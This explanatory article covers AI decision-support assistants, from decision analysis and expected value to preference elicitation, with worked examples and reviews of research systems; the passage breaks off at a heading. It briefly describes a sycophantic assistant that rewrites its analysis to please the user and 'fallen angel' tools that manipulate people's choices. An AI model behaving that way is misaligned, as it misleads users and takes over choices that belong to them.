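# AI assistants for decisions: cruxes, probabilities, moral weights and the risks of delegation

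## What a decision-support assistant does and the ideas behind it

A decision-support assistant is an AI system that helps a person make a decision but leaves the final choice to them. The decision may be about a medical treatment, a move to another city or a gift to charity. The assistant may be a program built for this purpose or an ordinary chatbot that someone asks for advice.

A decision-support assistant's work has five steps. First, it structures the decision by turning a vague worry into a list of options and the possible consequences of each. Second, it helps the person work out what they want. This is called elicitation, and it takes some effort because people seldom have a complete list of what matters to them and how much. Third, it assigns probabilities to uncertain outcomes. Fourth, if the choice involves ethics, it weighs the conflicting moral theories that the person finds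 credible. Fifth, it looks for cruxes, which are beliefs or values that would change the decision if the person changed their mind about them. Someone who learns that her choice between two flats depends entirely on whether she will keep her job next year knows to think about that question next.

Real conversations skip steps and return to earlier ones. Most of the steps are much older than chatbots, and it helps to see first how people did them by hand.

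### Decision analysis

The idea of weighing moral theories comes from philosophy. Most of the other ideas behind these assistants come from decision analysis, which took shape in the 1960s around Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford.

*Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002), a memoir of the field, begins with the operations research of the Second World War, when engineers and physicists advised the armed services on messy problems and rarely needed more than school algebra. As operations research matured, its practitioners turned to elegant mathematics for tidy problems and came to accept only probabilities that could be read as long-run frequencies. Raiffa, who was teaching statistics at Columbia, gradually stopped believing what he taught. The standard material on inference struck him as "not so much wrong but largely irrelevant" to decisions. A manager deciding whether to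 launch a product, for example, has no long run of identical launches to count. At Harvard, he and Robert Schlaifer, a classicist who had taught himself statistics, collected judgemental probabilities from design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford.

Howard reached the same idea by a different route. According to *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute to him from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, a participant in a seminar at General Electric asked whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. He answered "Of course", and then spent the night wondering how. He gave the name "decision analysis" to applying the theory to such problems. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, date the term to 1963. Howard first used it in a paper in 1966, and Raiffa,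 who had independently chosen the same name, used it in the title of his 1968 book.

Keeney, in *Decision Analysis: An Overview*, calls the method "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex for common sense alone. It has four ingredients: the options open to the person, the outcomes each option might lead to, the probability of each outcome, and the value the person sets on it. Expected value combines them. For an option *a*,

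EV(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*, *S*) × v(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, v(*o*) is the value of an outcome, and p(*o* | *a*, *S*) is the probability of that outcome if the person chooses *a*, given *S*, everything she currently knows. In words: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

The *S* matters because Howard, in a 1968 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, held that a probability describes somebody's state of knowledge rather than a physical property of the coin or the market. This lets the method handle one-off events, such as a single rocket launch. It also means that two people with different information can assign different probabilities to the same event without either being wrong.

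Howard illustrated what the formula leaves out with a bet of double or nothing on next year's salary. With a salary of 50,000 dollars and a fair coin, the expected value of the bet is 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 50,000 dollars, the same as the salary without the bet, yet Howard observed that few people would accept. Decision analysts conclude that money is the wrong measure to use for v(*o*), not that these people are confused. They replace it with a utility, a number that also reflects the person's attitude to risk. An expected value is therefore only as good as the account of preferences that went into it, and Howard thought that decision makers were often more perplexed by specifying their own preferences than by the mysteries of their environment.

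When several choices and chance events follow one another, analysts draw a decision tree. The tree branches at each choice and each chance event, and every path ends in a payoff. The analyst then works backwards from the payoffs. At each chance event, she replaces the branches with their expected value, and at each choice, she keeps only the best branch. This leaves one number for each initial option.

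A case from Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, shows how such a tree can help people who disagree. A British manufacturer's best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The product brought in 70 per cent of the company's revenue, and over eleven months of presentations the board had refused to change the design. Phillips interviewed the managers and built a tree with 20 paths for a new design and 30 for the old one, and the new design came out ahead. When the board met, members disputed various probabilities and financial figures, so they tried their own in the tree to see whether the result changed. Only three changes made together would have put the old design ahead, and nobody on the board believed all three. Having found that most of their disagreements were not cruxes, the board members approved the new design at that meeting, still without agreeing on the inputs.

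Arithmetic was a small part of decision analysis. Howard and Matheson complained that people mistook decision trees for decision analysis, which they compared to mistaking the scalpel for the surgery. In their experience, most of the effort goes into finding and formulating the right problem and interpreting the results. Raiffa came round to this view late, writing in 2002 that he had "completely missed the boat" in his 1968 book because he had been so taken with the mathematics that he neglected how people identify the problem, specify objectives and come up with alternatives.

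An obvious objection to this kind of analysis is that it builds a logical structure on guesses. Raiffa records the statistician Jimmy Savage's reply: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." This is a fair answer if the alternative is to use no judgement about the uncertainties at all. It is weaker against the worry that the finished analysis will look more reliable than the guesses behind it, and that worry gets more serious once a machine can produce the analysis in seconds.

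### Informing, recommending and deciding

An assistant informs when it sets out the options, the evidence and the likely consequences and leaves the ranking to the person. It recommends when it names one option as the best. It decides when its answer settles the matter, either because it acts on that answer itself or because the person adopts the answer without forming her own judgement. Both cases are delegation, which is not decision support in the sense used here.

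Phillips wants the analyst only to inform the client, without offering a "right" answer or giving instructions. His favourite client was Robb Wilmot, then head of Britain's largest computer company, who had to allocate £200 million to alternatives to mainframes. Wilmot sat with Phillips and changed one assumption after another, liking some results and disliking others, until he suddenly said that Phillips could close the computer because he now knew what to do. Phillips never learned what Wilmot decided and does not think it matters.

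Informing and recommending are harder to separate than this picture suggests. Any method that gives each option a single number also ranks the options. That ranking only shows what the person's own judgements imply if she supplied every probability and value, but if the assistant supplied half of them, it is the assistant's advice, however neutral the display. An assistant that draws up the list of options also steers the choice, because a person is unlikely to choose an option that isn't listed. An analysis can also inform one person while another uses it to persuade. In the case of the dangerous product, the managing director, who was already worried about a government ban, explained the decision tree to his reluctant board. In *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, Howard warned analysts against slipping into improper advocacy as their influence grew.

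Howard's papers on risks to life and health start from the principle that each person, and only that person, has the right to make decisions about their own risks or to delegate them. The principle permits a good deal of delegation, provided the person chooses it. Someone who asks an assistant for information and drifts into adopting its verdicts has at least come close to delegating without choosing to.

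### What language models added

Decision analysts used computers from early on, always for the arithmetic. In the mid-1960s Raiffa worked with William Schwartz, a chief of medicine who made his rounds with a hand calculator and came close to drawing a decision tree for each patient on the spot. Raiffa thought reference books were a more realistic goal, but later conceded that cheap computing had proved Schwartz right. In *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise*, Howard credited spreadsheet and decision-tree programs with speeding up evaluation. He admitted that decision analysis had "not become commonplace even in very important decisions" and hoped that "intelligent decision systems" would spread it. Some of his students had meanwhile brought probability and decision theory into AI research, which in the 1980s relied mostly on logic.

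All this software was used only after a person had done the hard part, which was formulating the problem. Phillips's program could roll back a tree of 50 paths, but the tree came from his interviews with managers. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can start from the person's own description of the problem. It can ask her questions, propose options she had not thought of, draft the tree and suggest the probabilities. It can therefore help with formulation, which Howard and Matheson thought took most of the effort and which Raiffa's book left out. But unlike a spreadsheet, a language model can supply the inputs as well as the sums, in equally fluent prose whether or not it has good evidence for them. The user may find it hard to tell afterwards which judgements were hers.

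### Forethought's sketches

*Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, is the fullest recent description of what such assistants could become. It describes five technologies, three of which directly support decisions. The other two, personalised courses of study and feeds that recommend content people will later be glad to have seen, bear on decisions only indirectly.

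Deep briefing is meant to do for anyone what a chief of staff does for a minister. The system first gathers context through a short conversation about the decision and what matters to the user, a search of her email or other files if she allows it, and some preliminary research. Then it looks for precedents, works out who has a stake and how much power they have, estimates what might happen, generates options and checks them for weak points. It also lists the main uncertainties, and where it cannot easily resolve one, it adds "find out more" to the options. The description comes closest to weighing moral theories in a line about assessing the options according to different perspectives. Finally, the system writes a brief on the top options and the trade-offs between them, with a confidence level for each point. The user can expand any part of it, or change an assumption and have the system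 run the analysis again, much as Wilmot did with Phillips at the keyboard.

Reflection scaffolding is for decisions people regret for reasons other than missing information. The system acts as a Socratic coach. It builds a psychological map of the user, which Forethought wants stored locally and encrypted. The user does most of the talking, and the system occasionally asks a question, repeats something back to her or objects to something that seems wrong. It also helps her distinguish what she wants from what she thinks she should want. A separate module monitors for signs of a mental health crisis and refers her to expert help.

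Guardian angels differ in that they step in without being asked. The system runs on top of a person's mail, documents and phone, looks for common pitfalls and signs of haste or fatigue, and intervenes when the person seems about to do something they would regret. The simplest version guards against heated emails and might suggest calmer wording or a wait before sending. Interventions range from a faint visual cue, through questions, to an explicit warning, and the strongest, which is optional, is an alert to a trusted third party. With that alert, the system goes beyond informing and recommending and takes action itself, though presumably under a rule the user agreed to when calmer.

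Forethought's *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* (2026), a companion piece from February, describes a tool that would supply the probabilities. A user would type in a question about the future, as in a web search, and the system would make it precise enough to forecast and return a likelihood. Forethought considers current systems comparable to strong human forecasters but calls their calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen) inconsistent. It also warns that people who trust such forecasts too much will make bad decisions.

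Forethought calls the January piece a "rough research note", says it is less confident in the note's methods and conclusions, and reports no trial of any of the tools. It says that basic versions are within reach but that reliability is the difficulty. Language models give standard advice well in standard situations and do worse the more a case depends on its details. This is a problem for a chief-of-staff tool, because people have little need for one in standard situations. A guardian angel that is often wrong would only annoy its user. Forethought also says that dedicated tools may be no better than ordinary chatbots, which many people already use for advice.

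Forethought raises two other cautions that are more fundamental than engineering problems. The first is that the people who would gain most from a reflective coach may be among the least likely to use one, since a person has to be somewhat open to change before starting. Forethought notes that this could matter to everybody else when those people are decision makers in governments and AI laboratories. The second concerns "fallen angels", its term for closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A map of someone's emotions and weak moments that helps a coach pick the right question would also help a salesman pick the right pitch, and the user might see little difference between the two.

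### A director with 100,000 dollars

An invented example illustrates the five steps. A foundation director has $100,000 to give to one project or split between two. A health programme would certainly produce 100 units of value if it received the full sum. A campaign for farmed hens, given the full sum, would produce 500 units if it succeeds and none if it fails, but the 500 units count only if animals matter morally. For now, she puts the probability that the campaign succeeds at 0.3 and the probability that animals matter morally at 0.6.

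| Input | Working number | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the health programme | 100, certain | value |
| Value of the hen campaign if it succeeds | 500, if animals matter morally | value |
| Probability that the campaign succeeds | 0.3 | fact |
| Credence that animals matter morally | 0.6 | moral |

The last two rows are both credences, meaning probabilities a person gives to claims. The director will know in a few years whether the campaign succeeded, and a forecaster with a good record could help her in the meantime. But she will never be able to observe whether hens matter, and philosophers disagree about whether a number like 0.6 belongs in the expected value formula at all. The choice of units is also a judgement, since somebody had to put human health and the lives of hens on one scale.

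An assistant that informs her would lay out the table, ask where each number came from and show how the comparison shifts as she changes them. One that recommends would name a grant. If she asked it which charity deserves the money and approved whatever it answered, the assistant would be making the decision for her.

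## Turning a question into options, outcomes and criteria

The foundation director will probably start by typing something like "Which health charity should get our grant this year?" That wording rules out the hen campaign before anyone has compared the options, and careful estimates later won't bring it back. It also assumes that one group gets all the money and that the money has to go out this year. So the first step is to define the decision by stating who is choosing, what they control and when they must choose. In her case, the question is how the foundation should use $100,000.

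For *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) interviewed five professionals from banking, marketing, consulting, construction and finance about using chatbots for decisions. Three complained about the slow back-and-forth needed to get a chatbot to understand the goal. One wanted it to ask clarifying questions and offer possible answers, so that it wouldn't just solve the wrong problem faster.

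The next step is to list the options. The director has two grants in mind, but she could also split the money, keep it for a year or pay for a small trial. An option that nobody lists gets no score, and the finished analysis will look just as complete without it. Language models are good at suggesting more options, but if a board member mentioned over lunch that he would match any grant to the health programme, a model can't take that offer into account unless somebody includes it in the prompt.

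The last two lists are easy to mix up. An uncertain event is something outside the person's control that may or may not happen, such as the hen campaign succeeding. A criterion is a way one result can be better than another, such as helping people more. People often list "risk" as a criterion when it belongs with the events, and this can change the answer.

### The director's decision tree

The director's tree starts with her choice of grant:

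- Fund the health programme: 100 units.
- Fund the hen campaign:
  - it succeeds (probability 0.3): 500 units if animals count, 0 if only people count;
  - it fails (probability 0.7): 0 units.
- Split the grant: no value yet.

The third branch is empty because nobody has told her what half the money would achieve. A half-funded campaign might have half the chance of success, or none.

Since no future event will settle whether animals count morally, she calculates the tree twice. If only people count, the campaign is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0 = 0, so the health programme is better at 100. If animals count too, the campaign is worth 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 0 = 150, so it is better than the health programme. The tree doesn't include a method for moral uncertainty, which she needs to combine the two results into one recommendation.

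### Weighted-criteria tables

A tree suits a choice that depends on what happens next. Many choices are hard for a different reason: the options differ in several ways at once. One flat is cheaper and another is closer to work. For these, analysts use a weighted-criteria table, also known as a decision matrix. Each option gets a score on each criterion, each criterion gets a weight, and the total for an option *a* is

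score(*a*) = Σ w(*c*) × s(*c*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the criteria *c*, w(*c*) is the weight of a criterion and s(*c*, *a*) is the option's score on it.

The formula works only if each criterion measures something the others do not. Suppose the director believes that animals count and puts expected value in the first row. She worries that the campaign will fail, so she adds a second row for the chance of success, which expected value already includes, and gives the two rows equal weight.

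| Criterion | Weight | Health programme | Hen campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.5 | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of success (per cent) | 0.5 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The health programme now wins, but only because she has counted the risk of failure twice. The 150 was already 500 multiplied by 0.3, and the extra row penalises the campaign again without her deciding how much risk should matter. If she dislikes risk for its own sake, she can change the values she puts on the outcomes instead.

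Weights also mean little without the scales they apply to. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, scored clinic schedules by dividing patients' total waiting time by 120 minutes and the provider's overtime by 60. On those scales, equal weights make a minute of overtime count twice as much as a minute of waiting, which someone who rates both as "equally important" may not realize.

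Another, less obvious limit of a weighted table is that some options can never come first, whatever the weights, even though someone might reasonably want one as a compromise. In a second problem, the same researchers compared eleven ways of running a minor injuries unit in an emergency department, each with an average waiting time and a number of opening hours per week. None of the eleven beats another on both measures, but four of them can never have the best weighted sum, because at any fixed rate of exchange between minutes and hours some other option scores better.

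### How language-model systems build the structure

An early system of this kind was DeLLMa, which Liu, Fu and colleagues described in 2024. It prompts a language model to list the unknown factors that could affect the outcome and to estimate how likely each is. The model then compares possible outcomes in pairs, and the program turns those comparisons into utilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The tests involved choosing which crop to plant or which share to buy, with the options given in advance. DeLLMa therefore automated most of the decision tree but did not come up with the options, which is the step that causes the director trouble.

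Criticality, a system built by Chang and colleagues, covers more of the process. The user gives it a question and a long report to draw on. The system follows the Paul-Elder framework, which is used to teach critical thinking and divides reasoning into eight elements: purpose, question at issue, assumptions, point of view, concepts, evidence, inferences and implications. The framework also includes nine standards for judging each element, among them clarity, breadth and fairness. The system writes one element at a time and lets the user correct it before writing the next, so a misread goal need not affect the later elements.

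Chang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented student, Marcus, who is using a 290-page report on the future of jobs to choose a career. The system switches off one of its own assumptions, about how fast people can master technical skills, because the report weakly contradicts it. Marcus switches it back on because the assumption is about him, while the report covers employers in general. He then weights each criterion from 1 to 10 in a decision matrix, and the ranking of careers changes as he adjusts the weights.

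The matrix makes it easy to ask where a score came from, but each score combines the user's preferences, the quality of the reasoning and the evidence in the report. A career can therefore score low because it is bad for Marcus or because the report has little to support it. His preferences also affect both the scores and the weights, which risks the double counting that misled the director.

In the evaluation, 13 people each made two decisions from documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who did not know which tool a person had used judged the Criticality rationales better, and participants often preferred Criticality. These results are encouraging, but the study was small, and people can argue well for a poor decision. In the earlier interviews, four of the five professionals wanted the system to recommend specific fixes, one preferred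 Socratic questions, and none wanted to be provoked. Recommended fixes save time, but a user who accepts them all does little of the critical thinking herself.

### Building an expert's rule one factor at a time

Some decisions depend on knowledge that an expert has never written down. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) argue in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* that a language model asked about such a decision will make up its own rule. In their method, the model suggests relevant factors and groups them under broader questions. The expert corrects the grouping and classifies combinations of answers as acceptable or not.

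The difficulty is the number of combinations. Three yes-or-no factors give eight, and twenty give more than a million. The method reduces this number by assuming monotonicity, which means that improving a factor never makes the decision worse.

One example is a research team deciding whether to answer a call for grant proposals. The three factors are whether the team understands the call, whether it has the resources, and whether its approach is innovative. If the expert would apply when the approach is innovative but the other two factors are missing, she must also apply in the three cases where the approach is innovative and at least one other factor is present. If she would not apply when only innovation is missing, she must also not apply in the three cases where innovation and at least one other factor are missing. These two answers settle all eight cases. The saving is smaller for other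 rules. An expert who requires at least two of the three factors has to answer six questions.

With a rule built this way, the expert can make innovation indispensable however good everything else is, which a weighted table cannot do. The monotonicity assumption does not always hold, though. A larger existing budget is a good sign for a charity up to a point, but beyond that it suggests that another grant would change little. Kovalerchuk and Fegley would reframe such a factor, for instance by asking separately whether the charity can survive and whether the grant would make a difference. They limit the method to decisions where monotonicity is plausible.

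Overall accuracy is a poor test of a rule that a model has guessed. If an expert would accept 10 cases in 1,000, a rule that rejects every case matches her decisions 99 per cent of the time but misses all 10 cases she wanted.

### When language models set the weights

Having language models play the people affected and supply the weights would be cheaper still. Boresta and colleagues tested whether such weights are steady enough to use. They had no human weights for comparison, so they checked whether the models were consistent and responded sensibly to the situation.

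In the clinic problem, three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, took the roles of intake, provider and scheduler. Each rated, from 1 to 9, the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime. At first the ratings looked sensible. The rating for waiting rose by 0.59 points on average when the description of the clinic showed longer waits, and the rating for overtime rose by 2.5 when it showed more overtime. Each role also rated its own concern higher than the other two roles did, in all twelve combinations of role and clinic condition.

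Then the agents deliberated for three rounds. When they exchanged only ratings, the expected difference between roles clearly remained in three of the twelve combinations and reversed in six. When they also exchanged arguments, it remained in one and reversed in three. The agents also responded less to the clinic's condition. In the last two rounds, 96 per cent of valid turns cited another agent's argument, while only 9 per cent of valid turns in the long-wait condition mentioned the average wait. Averaging the ratings necessarily kept the roles in their original order, because it pulls every rating towards the middle by the same proportion.

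For the emergency department, the researchers inferred the weights from choices between pairs of options. They showed each pair in both orders, so a consistent chooser would pick the first option half the time. The 9-billion-parameter version of the model picked it 85 to 90 per cent of the time, and taking the waiting times and opening hours into account did not make predictions of its choices more accurate. In thirty tests, ten per role, one option was better on both measures. This version picked the worse option in six of them, and each time the better option came second. The 27-billion-parameter version never made that mistake, but it chose the first option in 69 to 82 per cent of the harder comparisons.

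To see how this affected decisions, Boresta and colleagues compared two rules for using the weights. One uses their average. The other, a robust rule, picks the option whose worst score across the whole range of plausible weights is least bad. The two rules led to different schedules in ten of sixteen clinic comparisons and different arrangements in five of six emergency department comparisons. In one clinic case, the average weights led to 50 minutes of total waiting and 6 minutes of overtime, while the robust rule led to 23 minutes of waiting and 16 minutes of overtime.

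A changed decision does not always do much harm. In one emergency department case, the scores of the two choices differed by only 0.2 per cent at the average weights. The study also does not show which choice real patients would want, and larger models may be steadier than the small ones it tested. Still, if the director lets an assistant weigh her two grants, she can easily ask again with the grants in the opposite order to see whether its answer changes.

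### Whether to fix the criteria early

All these methods assume that the person can eventually say what matters. Suppose the director remembers, while filling in her table, that many of her donors gave money for human health. She could add a row for donors' wishes with a weight of 3. The table would look tidy, but she would still have to decide whether those wishes are one consideration among several or a limit on what she may do with the money.

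In *DARE*, Chatzimparmpas and Dimara call such decisions ill-defined, meaning that the goals, options or criteria may be missing, disputed or still changing. In an ordinary decision under uncertainty, the structure is fixed and only the outcome is unknown. Their examples of ill-defined decisions include choosing a career and deciding on a lockdown. They object that most decision tools let users adjust the weights but require them to supply the criteria in advance.

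The four principles of their alternative are deliberation, agency, resilience and empathy. The person and the system would work out the criteria in dialogue, and the person would keep control of the reasoning. The system would adapt as goals and data changed, and its design would take account of the people affected. A criterion starts as a rough idea, which the person tests and revises as she sees how the system represents it.

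The argument for fixing criteria early is strongest when many cases need the same treatment. Grant applicants have reason to complain if a committee changes its standards after reading their proposals. Fixed factors also make an expert's rule reusable, whereas each new yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations. And a person who can revise the criteria after seeing the scores can keep revising until her favourite option wins. In the clinic experiment, the agents' priorities drifted during discussion even though their roles never changed, which is another reason for caution. Those agents were models talking to each other, so the result may not apply to a person working with an assistant.

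These reasons are weaker for a one-off decision like the director's, and fixing the criteria before she understands the problem could lock in a mistake. She can leave the criteria open to change and still guard against fooling herself by writing down her first list before she sees any scores, then recording each change and the reason for it. Chang and colleagues also want systems to keep a record of users' edits. If the hen campaign moves into first place just after she deletes the row for donors' wishes, her board can see that in the record and ask her why.

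## Drawing out preferences and intuitions

The director didn't think of her donors until she was filling in her table. People often discover what matters to them when a particular case bothers them. "Something feels wrong about giving it all to the hens" may be a good reason to hesitate, but nobody can put it into a formula. The assistant has to find out whether the feeling comes from a criterion she left out, a weight she set too high, a limit on what she may do with the money, or a dislike of risk.

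### Kinds of question

An open question, such as "What would make you regret this grant?", lets the director raise things the assistant hasn't thought of, but she may find it hard to answer. A pairwise choice is easier because she only has to pick one of two possible grants, but a single pick reveals little about her reasons.

A trade-off question elicits a rate of exchange. Suppose for the moment that the director is sure animals count morally. The assistant asks what probability of success for the hen campaign would make her rate the two grants equally. If she answers 0.4, she values success at 100 / 0.4 = 250 units, half the figure in her table. Either the table is wrong or she dislikes risk more than the table allows for.

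The assistant can also invent a test case: "The campaign is certain to succeed, but your three largest donors will object. Do you still fund it?" This removes the risk of failure and leaves only the donors' objections to consider. Finally, it can offer a provisional answer and see how she reacts. If the hen campaign comes out ahead and she is dismayed, the analysis may have missed something, or she may just be uncomfortable with a correct answer. A sycophantic assistant, one that tends to side with or flatter its user, might rewrite the analysis as soon as she seems displeased.

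The idea of having a language model ask such questions goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes each, then predicted their answers to new cases. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered open questions, some answered yes-or-no questions and some judged invented cases. Others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead.

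The yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in all three subjects, but the study was too small to rule out chance for the moral one. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less. The email task shows why a written description can fail. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and then accepted one ending in ".edu". In the moral task, a participant who was asked about stealing from a large corporation replied that stealing to feed a family was probably fine but stealing to get back at the corporation was not, a distinction they might have left out of a written paragraph about stealing bread.

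### Choosing the next question

People will answer only so many questions, so an assistant needs a way to pick the useful ones. The standard method keeps a probability distribution over the preferences the user might have and repeats four steps:

1. Work out how much each possible question is expected to reduce the uncertainty about those preferences.
2. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
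3. Update the probabilities in light of the answer.
4. Stop if further answers would not change the choice.

The quantity in the first step is the expected information gain. For a question *x*,

EIG(*x*) = H[p(*y* | *x*)] − Σ p(*θ*) × H[p(*y* | *θ*, *x*)]

where *y* is the answer, *θ* is a candidate preference profile and the sum runs over the profiles. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 bits if the answer is certain and 1 bit if yes and no are equally likely. The formula takes the assistant's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the person's preferences.

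*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) explains the subtraction with the example of a system trying to learn someone's taste in films. If the system asks about their favourite ice cream, the first term is large because the answer is hard to predict. But the answer would be just as hard to predict if the system already knew their taste in films perfectly, so the second term cancels the first and the question is worthless.

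Two profiles are enough for the director's case. On the neutral profile, she values a successful campaign at the full 500 units, so the campaign is worth 150, as in her decision tree, compared with 100 for the health programme. On the cautious profile, she values success at 250, so the campaign is worth only 75. The assistant gives each profile a probability of 0.5 and considers three questions.

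| Question | Chance of yes, neutral | Chance of yes, cautious | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the profile were known (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you give up a sure 100 units for an even chance of 300? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Do you like short reports better than long ones? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Do you want the grant to do some good? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

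The 0.9 and 0.1 allow for the occasional answer that doesn't fit the profile. The assistant asks about the gamble. If the director says yes, the probability of the neutral profile rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the campaign is worth 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 75 = 142.5, so it wins. If she says no, the probability falls to 0.1, the campaign is worth 82.5 and the health programme wins. Her answer decides the grant.

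Suppose she says yes. A second gamble of the same kind would still yield 0.21 bits of information, but a no would only return the two profiles to even odds. The campaign would then be worth 112.5 and would still rank first, so an assistant that looks one question ahead stops here. An assistant that looks two questions ahead would find a 9 per cent chance that she says no twice, which would switch the grant to the health programme. With $100,000 at stake, two more questions seem worth asking.

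### BED-LLM and GUIDE

BED-LLM, a system Choudhury and colleagues built, has a language model list possible profiles of a person that fit the conversation so far, instead of using ready-made ones. The program discards any profile that makes an earlier answer too improbable and gives the rest equal weight. The model then drafts several multiple-choice questions and estimates how someone fitting each profile would answer. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

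The filter is there because language models fail to account for earlier answers. In a guessing game, GPT-4o-mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after the answers had established that the target was a man.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the system on 20 Questions, with a second language model giving the answers. Across three sets of 100 targets and a variety of language models, the success rate averaged 37.4 percentage points higher than when the model was simply told to ask good questions. GPT-4o identified 45 per cent of the celebrities with plain prompting and 86 per cent with BED-LLM. When it chose among the same candidate questions by its own judgement, it identified 50 per cent, so most of the improvement depended on doing the calculation explicitly. With BED-LLM but without the filter, it identified 52 per cent.

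Learning someone's taste in films is closer to a decision-support assistant's task than the guessing game is. In the film test, the system asked each of 200 simulated users five questions and recommended ten films, which a language model playing the user rated. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting, though plain prompting did comparatively better than in the guessing game. A version that chose questions only by how unpredictable the answer was, and so could choose one like the ice cream question, did no better than plain prompting.

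Multiple-choice questions alone would serve the director badly, because some of her concerns are limits and she has yet to put others into words. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of question in one system for choosing investments. It can ask an investor to compare two portfolios, to say which of two considerations matters more, or to confirm a rule such as a ceiling on risk. It can also propose a consideration the investor hasn't mentioned, and it converts free-text remarks into evidence about the same set of preferences. Its first guesses about an investor are based on people in similar circumstances from a survey of American investors, and a developer can inspect and edit those assumptions.

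GUIDE also differs in scoring questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. It stops once that uncertainty stays low for several rounds. The ranking is closer to what a decision maker needs than a full description of her preferences, although some uncertainty about it may concern only the lowest-ranked options.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, each with hidden preferences, who chose from 75 portfolios. They measured regret, the value an investor loses by taking the recommended portfolio instead of the best one. Averaged over 50 runs per investor, regret after one question was 0.278 with GUIDE, against 0.678 and 0.651 with two earlier systems. After five questions it was 0.038 with GUIDE, more than 90 per cent lower than with either earlier system. GUIDE had a smaller advantage over ordinary chatbots, reaching its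 lowest regret sooner than they did for two of the five investors and performing competitively for the other three.

GUIDE's head start did not come from the variety of its questions. A simpler version, which used the survey and could propose new considerations but only asked for comparisons between portfolios, began at 0.279. For two investors, this version also ended with lower regret, because the full system quickly reached a good recommendation and then drifted away from it with further questions. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a late question can look informative but disturb an estimate that was already good. Their stopping rule should end the conversation before that happens, but they switched it off for the comparison so that every method ran for 15 rounds.

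Neither system faced a human user in these tests. The simulated investors had fixed linear preferences, and GUIDE also models preferences as linear, so the test guaranteed that its model could fit them. Simulation may be least reliable for ethical choices. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with invented biographies, it imitated human answers well on article recommendations and email address formats, but not on when it is acceptable to steal bread.

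### Whether there is a stable preference to find

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable people's moral preferences are by asking them the same questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

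In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, answers to the three easy pairs hardly changed. On the three controversial pairs, between 12 and 14 per cent of answers differed from the one the same person usually gave. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. After each choice, participants were asked to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" straight away would therefore catch few of these changes.

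Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes in people's answers. On one controversial pair of patients, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Changes were more common when the two patients scored almost equally on the person's apparent priorities. Boerstler and colleagues inferred those priorities from the same people's choices, so a near-tie could mean either that someone sees the patients as equally deserving or that she has no settled view about how to compare them. In the first case, a wrong answer matters little by her own standards.

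Wavering also causes problems for the algorithm. In the worked example, a 10 per cent rate of stray answers did little damage because the formula allowed for it. But if someone gives BED-LLM one answer that her true profile makes very unlikely, its filter rejects that profile for the rest of the conversation. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) argues more generally that the value of choosing moral questions adaptively depends on one's assumptions about how much people's preferences and answers vary.

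Counting changed answers doesn't show why people change them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. They first asked open questions about which facts should count, then built a comparison from two facts the person had named, and finally presented two of the pairs that had produced unstable answers in the earlier study. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview. Six expressed uncertainty, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision.

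The interviews also revealed preferences that a set of weights would not capture. Ten people used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. People also gave different reasons for counting the same fact. Some held past drinking against a patient because drinking might damage the new kidney, and others because they blamed the patient for the illness. These two groups could agree on every pair of patients until the assistant described one who had stopped drinking for good.

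### Preferences partly made by the questions

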